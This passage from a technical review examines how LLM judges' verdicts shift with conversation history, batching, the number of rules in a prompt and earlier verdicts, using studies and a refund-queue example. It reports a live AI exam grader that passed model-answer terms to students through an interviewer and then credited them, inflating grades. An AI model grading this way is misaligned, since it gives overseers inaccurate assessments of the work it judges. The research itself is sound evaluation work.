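Conversation history also changed the students' positions relative to one another. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades keep students in the same relative positions, was 0.37 between alphabetical and independent grading and 0.51 between reverse and independent grading. Between separate independent runs on the full set of 180 reports, it was at least 0.67. Averaging three runs should have raised the agreement, so noise is unlikely to explain the lower figures.

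Zhou and colleagues conclude that conversation history moves the model away from human standards, but their evidence is thin. Independent grading put 42% of the reports that teaching assistants had graded low in its bottom fifth, while the two sequential orders put 33% and 25% there. Those percentages are consistent with 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12. When the cut-off was the bottom two-fifths, independent grading and reverse order both put 50% of these reports there.

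Dutta and Moharir (2026) found in *Stability vs. Manipulability* that judges who keep their verdicts when asked again neutrally often reverse them when someone objects.

### An examiner that graded as it went along

Leniency is easier to see in a chat-based exam at the University of Illinois. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe how one AI agent interviewed a student by text while a second, hidden from the student, did the grading. After every message, the grader analysed the conversation, updated its record of which criteria the student had met, and told the interviewer what to pursue next. The final grade came from that record.

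Eleven students on a course about AI made 41 attempts, 40 of which received a grade. The evaluator, which ran on GPT-5.2, gave 20 of those 40 the top grade, "Excellent". After the semester, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5 grade the finished transcripts under the same rules, without seeing the original grades, and it gave the top grade to two. The McNemar statistic for this drop is at least 14.7, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

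The difference might have come from the change of model, so they repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2, which had given the original grades. When both models graded whole transcripts, they agreed exactly on 65% of the attempts and were within one grade on 39 of 40. Each agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time. GPT-5.2 therefore graded differently when it read the whole exam at the end than when it built up its verdict during the exam.

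The rules gave full credit only for points that students raised without detailed prompting. During an exam, the evaluator sometimes included terms from the model answer in its guidance to the interviewer, the interviewer passed them on to the student, and the evaluator then credited the student for them. Challen and Zilles reproduced this with a simulated student who knew everything but didn't volunteer any of it. Under the rules, this student should have received at most the second-highest grade. The live evaluator gave the student the highest grade, but the student received only the third-highest when the transcript was graded later.

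This kind of leniency arose within one student's case and did not carry over to the next student. Challen and Zilles do not report whether the provisional grades rose message by message. In the shop, the equivalent would be a refund chat in which a customer adds details over ten messages while the model keeps revising its judgement of the claim. The model might treat a detail as the customer's evidence when the model had supplied it in a question.

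Whether the original grades were wrong depends partly on the grader. The two researchers regraded ten transcripts and agreed on only six. One was more lenient than both models had been on the finished transcripts, and the other was stricter. The original grades were at the lenient end of the range. Challen and Zilles plan to use the live grades only to steer the conversation and to take the official grade from a second reading of the whole transcript. If the two grades differ, an instructor would review the case. The median attempt already took 20 model calls and cost $0.27, so one more reading would add little to the cost.

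### A fresh context for each case

Temkit recommends a fresh session for each item, while Zhou and colleagues recommend one for each batch of reports. A fresh context for each item removes the influence of earlier verdicts, even if the people using the judge don't know which way those verdicts would bias it.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 48 mathematics problems whose details arrived over several messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of them when it could see its own earlier replies and 90% when it saw only the user's messages. Mistral-7B solved 6% with its replies visible and 35% without them. Llama-4 Scout also did better without its replies, but not significantly. The study measured problem-solving rather than shifts in a standard, but it shows that a model's own earlier output can make its later answers worse even when the facts are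 the same.

Some cases need information from earlier messages. In a second experiment by Şenol, models had to track things like budgets and stock over 100 messages. When they saw the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty messages. When they saw a summary of the current state instead, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. This is the best case, because the summary came from a program that made no mistakes. A shop could do something similar by giving the judge the order record and the customer's statements but not its own provisional verdicts.

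Temkit warns that fresh contexts cost more because they lose the benefit of prompt caching, in which a provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Whether they do depends on the alternative, and they can cost less than one long conversation. Suppose the shop's refund policy takes 2,000 tokens, each request with its verdict takes 300, and there are 200 requests a day. With fresh contexts, the model would read about 460,000 tokens a day. In a single conversation, it would reread the policy and all the earlier requests each time, for a total of about 6.4 million. Even if repeated text cost only a tenth of the normal price, the conversation would cost as much as about 700,000 tokens at full price.

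The shop would save money by batching requests. Ten prompts of twenty requests each would need about 80,000 tokens, because the policy would appear ten times instead of 200. Fresh contexts would cost nearly six times as much, before any discount for the repeated policy. Temkit suggests that anyone who can't afford fresh contexts for every item should keep them for high-stakes decisions and for items on which the model is unsure. Identifying the unsure items requires either a few repeated runs or access to the model's word probabilities.

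A fresh context does not remove a constant bias, such as GPT-4.1 Nano's apparent strictness about code. The shop could correct such a bias by putting the same few worked examples into every prompt. These examples would also influence the verdicts, but they would be the same for every customer, unlike a growing conversation or past cases retrieved separately for each request.

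## Many items or many rules in one prompt

Batching saves money because the instructions go to the model once per batch instead of once per item. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* that coding 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 calls with one text and one question per prompt, and 4,000 with 25 texts and all four questions per prompt.

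Batching is harmless if a judge gives an item the same verdict whatever its slot (its position in the batch), whichever other items share the prompt, and whatever order those other items are in. Xie and Alanwar (2026) call this property separability in *Judged in Company*. A language model's design doesn't guarantee separability. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has already read the other 24 and written eleven verdicts.

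### The same item in a different batch

Xie and Alanwar tested separability on three tasks with 2,000 items each. Models rated the harm in social-media comments from 0 to 4, with 2 or more counting as flagged. They graded students' short science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct, with only "correct" counting as a pass. They also predicted customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews, with four or more stars counting as positive. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and in three random partitions of the items into batches of 25. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect their judgements.

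One student wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance, and human graders marked the answer correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when the prompt contained no other answers. In three random batches, the model marked it partly correct twice and correct once, with a probability of at least 0.85 each time.

When the same items were randomly split into batches a second time, 11% to 22% of the harm and grading decisions flipped, depending on the model and the task. Any trivial change to the prompt might cause some of these flips, so Xie and Alanwar also kept the batches the same and either renamed the items' labels or reworded the instruction. The larger of these two effects was a flip in 4.2% to 8.4% of decisions. Rounding noise from the way the server groups prompts flipped only 0.5% to 2.1%. Splitting the items differently flipped 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points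 more decisions than the largest of these baselines.

Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were steadier, but regrouping the items still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than the largest baseline. Xie and Alanwar had earlier found the same effect in Jev, a closed judge. Grading Chinese comments in batches of 16 instead of one at a time changed 9% to 11% of its decisions, while two runs of the same batches differed on less than 2%.

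Star ratings were much more stable. The number of stars changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, but usually from one to two or from four to five, so only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions flipped. The task is easy, and few reviews lie near the cut-off. A refund queue probably contains both clear and borderline cases, and the shop can't rely on the model's confidence to separate them. On harm and grading, 6% to 21% of decisions flipped even among items the model had judged with high confidence on their own. Smaller batches don't help much. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty.

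### Position, neighbours and earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar varied parts of the context separately to find out which mattered. When they shuffled each batch without changing its members, Qwen3-8B flipped 12.8% of its harm decisions. When they drew entirely new batches, it flipped 14.9%. The 2.1-point difference, about a seventh of the flips with new batches, depends on which items share the prompt. When they kept each item's slot but gave it new neighbours, the model flipped 13.0%, so the slot accounts for the 1.9-point difference from entirely new batches.

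Most of the remaining flips came from the order of the neighbours. Across the five smaller models, that order accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation that a new partition caused in the judge's underlying scores, and the item's own slot accounted for 9% to 32%. Batch membership accounted for 1% to 25% in the first estimates, which a later experiment with nine orders of every batch narrowed to between 11% and 22%. Items in the first slot were the most stable, probably because the model had not yet written any other verdicts when it judged them. Reordering their neighbours flipped 4.0% of the decisions on these items, compared with about 10% to 12% in the other slots tested.

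Temkit's histories contained both earlier items and earlier verdicts, so they could not show which influenced the model. Xie and Alanwar separated the two by stopping the model just before its verdict on a chosen item and editing the text in its context. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions on harm and grading. Replacing only the texts of the neighbouring items changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, which is less than the sum of the separate effects. The effects therefore overlap, and a mismatch between texts and verdicts may also affect the model's decisions.

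The content of the earlier verdicts mattered too. Lowering each of them by one level, where possible, changed 8% to 54% of decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged the same neighbours alone changed only 2% to 12%. Verdicts in one batch are therefore not independent, and statisticians may need to model them as a chain. The figures count flips in both directions, so they don't show whether a verdict follows the ones before it or moves away from them.

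### Why small changes in score flip many verdicts

Suppose the judge gives each request a hidden score and approves it if the score is above a cut-off. The context moves the score a little up or down. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, so that the judge approves half of all requests, the share of verdicts that flip between two random contexts is

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π,

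where D is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the context. With D = 1%, 4.5% of verdicts flip. With D = 10%, 14.4% flip. Ten times the variance causes only about three times as many flips, but even a very small variance causes a noticeable number.

The square root appears because scores typically move by about a standard deviation, which is the square root of a variance. A verdict flips if its score was within about that distance of the cut-off, and the number of such requests is proportional to the distance. If the shop approves 90% of requests, fewer scores lie near the cut-off, so a context share of 10% flips about 6% of verdicts instead of 14%.

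A change of this size barely affects AUROC, the usual measure of a judge's quality. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, and it falls in proportion to D, not its square root. By Xie and Alanwar's formula, if the context supplies a tenth of the variance among items with the same human label, an AUROC of 0.80 falls by only about 0.012, while up to 14% of the verdicts on those items flip. In their main experiment, AUROC on harm and grading changed by between −0.033 and +0.010 when the models judged in batches. It rose for the larger models on the harm task.

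The formula depends on a simplified model in which the context affects every item equally. Xie and Alanwar checked the model against patterns they had not used to fit it, and most of its predictions were within a percentage point. It missed some items whose verdicts changed in at least one of fifteen batches, so the context probably matters more for some items than for others.

### How batching can pass an accuracy test

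Pipal and colleagues conclude that batches of 25 to 100 items per prompt are safe for most current models. They had eight models from four companies classify 3,962 tweets, already coded by human experts, in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with one, while token costs fell by more than 80%. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, lost 27 to 36 percentage points at the largest batch sizes.

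*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing papers for a medical review. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 98% of the relevant papers at every batch size, even with all 790 abstracts in one prompt. GPT-5 mini found 88% in batches of 200 but only 48% in batches of 400.

These results are compatible with Xie and Alanwar's. If a judge is wrong about 20% of requests in each of two partitions, its accuracy is 80% both times. The flip rate could be zero, if it makes the same mistakes, or 40%, if it makes entirely different ones. In general, for verdicts with two possible values,

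flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items the judge gets wrong both times. Accuracy depends only on e₁ and e₂.

Neither study of batch size kept the size fixed while changing which items were grouped together. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order. Fagerberg and colleagues ran each batch size ten times with the papers in the same order, so their repeats measured noise, not the effect of which papers shared a batch. Both studies' results suggest that the models did not judge each item independently of the rest of the batch. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant papers when it read papers one at a time and 98% in batches of 200. Some of Pipal and colleagues' models became better at naming a tweet's topic in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets indicated which topics to expect.

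Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models choose papers for five software-engineering reviews, both one at a time and in batches of 20. In one review, batching raised Llama 3.3 70B's F2 score, which penalises missed papers more than wrongly included ones, from 0.37 to 0.46. But of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 became right and 85 became wrong.

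Ranking tests can also miss these changes. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), five models that scored several passages in one prompt were almost equally good at ranking them. When the order of the passages changed, the sets of passages that scored above a fixed cut-off overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84.

Whether batching is safe therefore depends on how the verdicts are used. A researcher estimating what share of tweets mention a topic can tolerate flips that cancel out, and Pipal and colleagues point out that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders. But if refund requests are judged in hourly batches, a customer's refund can depend on who else asked that hour, even if the errors cancel out across customers.

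### Whether batches approve more

Flips do not always cancel out, so batching can shift the overall rate. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it read them one at a time but only 31% in batches. Granite's flag rate fell from 59% to 43%, and the rates of three of the four larger models fell by 9 to 17 points. Since an unflagged comment stays up, these judges became more lenient. On the science answers, however, two models became stricter in batches: Qwen3-4B's pass rate fell from 43% to 34%, and the largest GLM-4 model's fell from 54% to 42%. Qwen3-14B became more lenient, and its pass rate rose from 36% to 44%.

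In most of these large shifts, fewer items reached the upper part of the scale. The upper part means approval for a comment but failure for an answer. If that pattern is general, batching could raise or lower approvals depending on which end of the scale means approval. Xie and Alanwar did not reverse a scale to test this.

The mix of items in the batch may also matter. In Hida and colleagues' study, the net shift toward including papers varied with the share of papers that were actually relevant:

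| Relevant papers in the review | Llama 3.3 70B, net shift in points | GPT-5 mini, net shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more papers in batches when relevant papers were rare, and far fewer when they made up half the review. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because adding a sentence to the batch prompts about the expected share of relevant papers changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions. But only one review was balanced, and it may also have differed from the others in ways besides its share of relevant papers.

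One possible explanation is threshold priming, an effect known from earlier studies of human judges. People who assess how relevant documents are to a search tend to score later documents higher if the first ones were poor. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* found the same effect in models by placing either irrelevant or highly relevant passages before fairly relevant ones. With four passages in each group, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models each scored the later passages higher after irrelevant ones than after highly relevant ones on eight or nine of the ten search topics. With eight in each group, the larger Llama 2 model showed the opposite effect, though it was only just significant (p = 0.049).

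A contrast effect would produce Llama 3.3's pattern, because a borderline paper looks better among irrelevant papers than among relevant ones. Hida and colleagues suggest instead that the model may adjust its decisions to bring the share of papers it includes in each batch closer to a middling level. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Either mechanism would make it harder to tell a change in the judge from a change in the mix of cases. If a careless courier fills the shop's batches with strong claims for broken goods, a borderline claim might do worse than an identical one would have done the week before. The mix can't affect the verdict in this way when the judge sees each claim alone.

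### Voting, or one item per prompt

The shop could keep its batches but run each one in several orders and take the majority verdict for each request, a method known as BatchPrompt. When Xie and Alanwar tried this with their five smaller models, 71% to 76% of the flips between two partitions remained with three orders, 60% to 69% with five and 52% to 60% with nine. The cost rose in proportion to the number of orders.

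Flips decrease slowly partly because they fall with roughly the square root of the number of orders. Averaging scores over nine orders divides the variance from order and slot by nine but the flips by only about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how close each score was to the cut-off. Reordering also doesn't change which other items are in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar estimate that even with unlimited orders, the majority verdicts of two different batches would disagree on 4.5% to 8.9% of items.

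Judging an item in several batches, each with different other items, and taking the majority verdict removes the remaining variation. But the result is the judge's typical verdict in a batch, which can differ from its verdict on the item alone. A single random batch disagreed with single-item judging on 10.9% to 19.8% of the harm and grading decisions, and the majority of fifteen batches still disagreed on 8.4% to 17.8%. A team that switches from single-item judging to batches would therefore change its standard, even if it used voting.

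Judging an item alone doesn't always give the better verdict. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, human labels matched the majority verdict across fifteen batches on more than half of the items where it differed from the single-item verdict. The argument for judging refund requests one at a time is that no customer's refund then depends on the other customers in the queue.

Prompt caching also makes judging each item in a fresh context cheaper than it seems. If the shared instructions take S tokens, each item takes L, and cached text costs a fraction c of the normal price, an item judged alone costs the equivalent of cS + L full-price tokens. In an uncached batch of k items, it costs S/k + L. For the shop's 2,000-token policy and 300-token requests, with cached text at a tenth of the price, a request costs 500 tokens alone and 400 in a batch of twenty. Over a day, caching cuts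 the cost of fresh contexts from 460,000 tokens to 100,000, compared with 80,000 for batches, so it recovers about 95% of what batching would save. If batches held fewer than ten requests, judging each request alone with caching would be cheaper.

Batches can use the cache too, which would bring the shop's total down to 62,000. These figures leave out the price of storing the text in the cache and any extra cost of output. The shop must put all the shared text before the request, because the cache works only on the beginning of a prompt. Some models cache only beginnings of at least 4,096 tokens, so a 2,000-token policy may be too short to cache. Anyone who runs their own model can instead prevent the rest of the batch from influencing how the model reads and judges each item.

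### Many rules in one prompt

Judging requests one at a time still leaves many rules in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on medical conversations when it checked one criterion per prompt and when it checked up to ten together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the individual criteria, but all its verdicts matched on only 36% of the conversations. Noise can't explain these differences, since repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time.

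Judges tend to be more lenient when one prompt contains many rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 exchanges between users and AI models, and 57 short rules based on OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judges checked the rules five times in separate prompts and five times in a single prompt, with a verdict on each rule. For each judge, the violation rate differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the judge found fewer violations of almost all of those rules when it checked all 57 together.

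In one exchange, an AI model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old, gave a dose and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the exchange against only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked the full set of rules.

Many of the largest shifts were on rules of style, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". But all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a safety-critical rule that forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given. At least one judge, however, found more violations of the rule on preventing imminent harm when given the full set. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same response, so the shifts must have come from how they judged individual rules, not from how they combined those verdicts.

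A judge that finds fewer violations is not necessarily making more mistakes. The rules have no official answers, and a judge that sees only "Be creative" may find violations in plain factual replies that nobody would object to. Reading one rule in the light of others can also be correct. If a shop has one rule refusing refunds after 30 days and another making an exception for faulty goods, it wants the second to limit the first. Liao and colleagues accept this, but argue that whoever writes the rules should state such priorities instead of leaving them to the judge.

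They also found that longer sets of rules caused more conflicts. The overall verdict contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this rise occurs simply because more rules give more chances for error. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 4% of cases with two rules and in 68% with 57. The rise therefore does not show how quickly leniency toward any one rule grows.

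Pipal and colleagues' results suggest that the number of questions matters more than the length of the prompt. For seven of their eight models, asking 25 questions about each tweet instead of one question lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points. A prompt as long as the 25-question one, but with only four questions and some background text, did no worse than an ordinary four-question prompt.

These findings imply that a growing policy document could make the judge's standard drift toward more approvals, even if the model snapshot stays the same and every request has a fresh context. Liao and colleagues did not measure this effect. Suppose the shop starts with five rules and adds another after every dispute until it has fifty. If the judge catches 90% of late requests under the short policy and 80% under the long one, the share of late requests it approves doubles from 10% to 20%.

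The shop's overall approval rate might still fall, because each new rule adds a reason to deny a refund. The drift would appear in requests that break only the old rules. It might be smaller than in Liao and colleagues' experiment, since a 30-day limit leaves less room for interpretation than "Be warm".

No remedy worked for every judge. Requiring a written verdict on each rule before the overall verdict reduced conflicts for three of the six judges and increased them for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Labelling the rules by authority also helped three and increased conflicts for the same two. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its separate verdicts cut its conflict rate from 71% to 38%, but this treats the separate verdicts as correct even where they are too strict. Automatically rewriting the rules to add explicit priorities and exemptions resolved conflicts in 18% to 21% of cases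 and created new ones in 4%.

In their December summary, Liao and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because developers usually reward models for following one rule at a time. The shop can't change how models are trained, but it can check the few rules it regards as absolute in separate prompts, with their stated exceptions. It can also rerun the judge on the same old requests whenever someone edits the policy.

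## What dependence between verdicts does to approval rates

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that one approval made the next less likely in three judges. If each approval instead made the next more likely, the effect might build up until the judge approved almost anything by the end of a long batch.

Li and Ding gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 30 research proposals in one prompt, and each model accepted or rejected them in turn. They repeated this 200 times, each time in a new random order, and used the same 200 orders for every model, which gave 6,000 verdicts per model. Xie and Alanwar found that verdicts can flip depending on which items share a prompt, but that can't have happened here because every batch held the same proposals.

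Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Some of this gap could arise because a proposal can't follow itself. After an acceptance, the 29 proposals that could come next include one fewer that the judge would accept. A judge that always accepted the same proposals, whatever the order, would therefore show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. Even the low end of Gemini's interval is above that.

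### A model of a judge working through a batch

Li and Ding describe the chance that the judge accepts an item as

P(accept) = σ(θ + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + … + β_K y_K + γf + u), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. The terms are:

- θ is the item's quality in the eyes of this judge, whether or not a human expert would agree.
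- y₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous item and 0 if it rejected it, y₂ is the same for the item before that, and so on. K is the memory depth, the number of earlier verdicts that matter. A negative β means that an earlier acceptance lowers the chance of another.
- f is 1 for the first item in the batch and 0 for all others, so γ is the effect of coming first.
- u is the leniency of the whole batch. Each batch gets one value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_b². A negative u makes the judge stricter on every item in that batch.

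Statisticians call this a Markov generalised linear mixed model. "Markov" means that only the last few verdicts matter, and "mixed" means that the model combines fixed effects, such as θ, with a random effect, u.

The previous verdict was enough to model Gemini's decisions, while modelling those of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 required the previous three. The coefficient on the latest verdict was negative for all three judges. For Gemini it was −0.53, so a proposal with a 73% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 61% chance after an acceptance in the same batch. This 12-point drop is larger than the gap in the raw data, partly because acceptances cluster in lenient batches, which hides some of the effect in the raw data.

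Claude's three coefficients were −1.06, −0.38 and −0.31. A proposal with an 80% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have a 58% chance if only the latest of those three verdicts had been an acceptance, and a 41% chance if all three had been.

The effect of coming first differed between judges. The fitted γ was −0.53 for Gemini and +1.88 for Claude, so Claude was much more generous to the first proposal than to later ones. Li and Ding nevertheless write that the patterns they show for Gemini, which include a low acceptance rate for the first proposal, look similar for the other two judges.

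To test the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches of the same proposals in new orders. They kept the fitted coefficients fixed, simulated 500 sets of verdicts for those orders, and compared the simulations with the real verdicts. For each judge they checked 12 transition rates, such as how often an acceptance came two places after a rejection. The simulations' 95% intervals covered 34 of the 36 rates, even though the intervals were only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide. Both misses were for GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted proposals two or three places after a rejection slightly more often than predicted.

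The result is slightly weaker evidence than 34 separate successes would be, because the four rates at each distance must add up to 100%. The model also has no term for a gradual trend from the second item to the thirtieth, and such a trend would be hard to detect in rates pooled over a whole batch. Li and Ding call the model a working model, meaning that it summarises the verdicts without describing how a language model produces them.

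Chen and colleagues found negative dependence between successive decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, for pitches in the same place, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case made no difference once the researchers accounted for the previous decision, which favours the gambler's fallacy over contrast with a strong case. Li and Ding's model includes earlier verdicts but not the quality of earlier items, so its negative β could reflect either.

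Language models show something like the gambler's fallacy when they invent random sequences. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked models to simulate coin flips, the models switched between heads and tails too often and avoided long runs, frequently more than people do. No one has tested whether the same habit affects verdicts on real cases.

### Why the approval rate settles

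As an illustration, suppose that Gemini's verdict depends only on the previous one, at the two rates in the raw data. Let p be the share of items it accepts once the batch is under way. A share 1 − p of items then follow a rejection and a share p follow an acceptance, so

p = 0.73(1 − p) + 0.666p.

The solution is p = 0.73 / 1.064 = 0.686. This equals Gemini's observed acceptance rate, but the match only confirms the arithmetic, since all three numbers come from the same verdicts.

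The rate returns to this level from any starting point. If the judge accepts the first item, the chance of acceptance is 66.6% for the second, 68.7% for the third and 68.6% for the fourth. If it rejects the first item, the chances are 73.0%, 68.3% and 68.6%. Each step multiplies the difference from the settled rate by 0.666 − 0.730, or −0.064, so the difference changes sign and almost disappears. The same argument works for items of different quality in Li and Ding's model with one remembered verdict. Each further item removes at least 87% of an earlier verdict's remaining influence with Gemini's coefficient, and at least 74% with Claude's.

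The approval rate would also level off under positive dependence. If a judge accepted 60% of items after a rejection and 80% after an acceptance, its rate would settle at 75%. The rate would reach 100% only if an acceptance guaranteed that the next item would be accepted. A memory of a few verdicts is therefore a poor explanation for an approval rate that keeps rising over hundreds of cases. That fits the conversation-history experiment, in which Temkit found almost no further change after the fifth verdict.

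Negative dependence also slightly dampens real changes. If better evidence from customers raised both of Gemini's rates by 10 points, its overall approval rate would rise by only 9.4 points.

For individual customers, the approval rates at the first few positions in a queue matter more than the rate they settle to. With Claude's coefficients and six equally good items, the one-verdict model gives the first item a 91% chance of acceptance, the second 42%, the third 54% and the rest about 51%. The second item's chance is lowest because it nearly always follows an acceptance, which makes another acceptance less likely. Two identical, consecutive refund claims could therefore have very different chances of approval.

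Batch size therefore also affects the approval rate. The average of those chances is 57% in a batch of six but would be 52% in a batch of thirty, because the first place, where approval is more likely, has less weight in the average. If the shop moved from small batches to large ones, its approval rate could fall by several points with the same judge, the same policy and equally good requests. This is an extrapolation, since Li and Ding fitted the coefficients only to batches of thirty.

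### Strict batches and lenient batches

Strictness varied a lot from batch to batch. The variance of u was 0.446 for Gemini, 0.418 for Claude and 1.173 for GPT-5.4-mini. To see what Gemini's figure means, take an item that it accepts 68.6% of the time in an average batch. On the scale inside σ, 68.6% corresponds to ln(0.686 / 0.314) = 0.78, and one standard deviation of u is √0.446 = 0.67. The chance of acceptance is then

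- σ(0.78 − 0.67) ≈ 53% in a batch one standard deviation stricter than average, and
- σ(0.78 + 0.67) ≈ 81% in a batch one standard deviation more lenient.

This is also an illustration, because 68.6% is Gemini's average over all 30 proposals and not the rate for any one of them. By the same calculation, the approval rate would range from 41% to 86% for an item that GPT-5.4-mini accepts at its average rate of 67.5%.

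Every batch had the same mix of proposals, so the differences must come from the order, from random variation in the judge's output or from something in the service that runs the judge. The first few verdicts may set a standard for the rest of the batch. We can't use the model to separate that effect from chance, because u includes anything that moves a whole batch together.

Strictness that varies at random between batches can look like drift. If Monday's batches happen to be lenient and Tuesday's strict, the approval rate falls overnight even though the judge's policy hasn't changed. Adding more requests to the same batches does little to prevent this, because all requests in a batch share the same u.

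The usual sample-size calculation assumes independent verdicts, so it underestimates the number of cases needed. When verdicts come in batches of k, that number must be multiplied by about 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts in the same batch. With Gemini's batch variance and requests as borderline as the item above, ρ is about 0.08. For the shop's batches of twenty, the factor is about 2.6, so detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take roughly 3,800 requests per period instead of 1,470. The real number would probably be lower, because verdicts on requests with obvious answers vary less and the negative dependence between neighbours cancels a little of the variation.

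Varying strictness also pulls an item's long-run approval rate toward 50%. The item that Gemini accepts 68.6% of the time in an average batch would be accepted about 67% of the time over many batches, because a strict batch lowers its chance by more than an equally lenient one raises it. For an item below 50%, the lenient batch has the larger effect, so the long-run rate rises.

### Finding the best item and comparing two groups

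A common way to handle order effects is to show the judge the same items in many random orders and score each item by the share of batches in which the judge accepts it. Li and Ding show that this usually identifies the best item. Over many shuffles, every item appears about equally often in each position and in about the same range of strict and lenient batches. Because σ always rises with θ, the best item gets the highest share.

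Items still differ slightly because no item ever follows itself. If acceptances hurt whatever comes next, the best item has a slight advantage, because only the other items ever have to follow it. Li and Ding's proof therefore requires a minimum gap between the top two items. With 30 items and one remembered verdict, that minimum is about 2.3 percentage points for Gemini's coefficient and 6.4 for Claude's. The method may well succeed with smaller gaps, but the proof doesn't cover them.

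Comparing the average quality of two groups is harder. Suppose group A contains two proposals with qualities 3 and −1, and group B contains two with quality 1, so both groups average 1. Even without order effects, the judge would accept group A's proposals 95% and 27% of the time, an average of 61%, and each of group B's 73% of the time. Group B would appear better by 12 percentage points. Group A's excellent proposal gains little from its extra quality because its chance of acceptance can't exceed 100%, while the weak one loses a lot.

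When the groups are large and the order is random, the difference between their average acceptance rates approaches roughly

π′(μ)δ + ½π″(μ)(s_A² − s_B²).

Here δ is the true difference in average quality, μ is the midpoint of the two averages, and s_A² and s_B² are the variances of quality within the groups. The curve π links an item's quality to its average chance of acceptance, and π′ and π″ are its slope and curvature. The second term is a bias that appears when quality varies more in one group than in the other. It favours the more varied group when acceptance is rare and the more uniform group when acceptance is common.

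The number of batches doesn't appear in the formula, so adding batches only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.11. A good method would rank each group higher half the time. With averaging, the more varied group came out ahead in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and 98% with 150. A test at the 5% level found a nonexistent difference in 18% of simulations with 30 batches and 55% with 150. When the groups were equally varied and one was better, averaging did as well as the more complicated method.

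Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the analyst wants to know. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average of θ. If the shop only wants to know whether the judge approves more claims from one group of customers than from another, the difference in approval rates answers that and needs no correction. The problem arises when someone uses that difference to measure how much better the claims were. The problem doesn't come from the dependence between verdicts, as the example with four proposals shows. Dependence and varying strictness only change the shape of the curve.

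The bias is mostly absent when the shop re-scores the same requests in two separate months, because the requests are equally varied both times. It could return if the new judge separated good requests from bad ones more sharply than the old judge.

### Fitting the model or balancing the order

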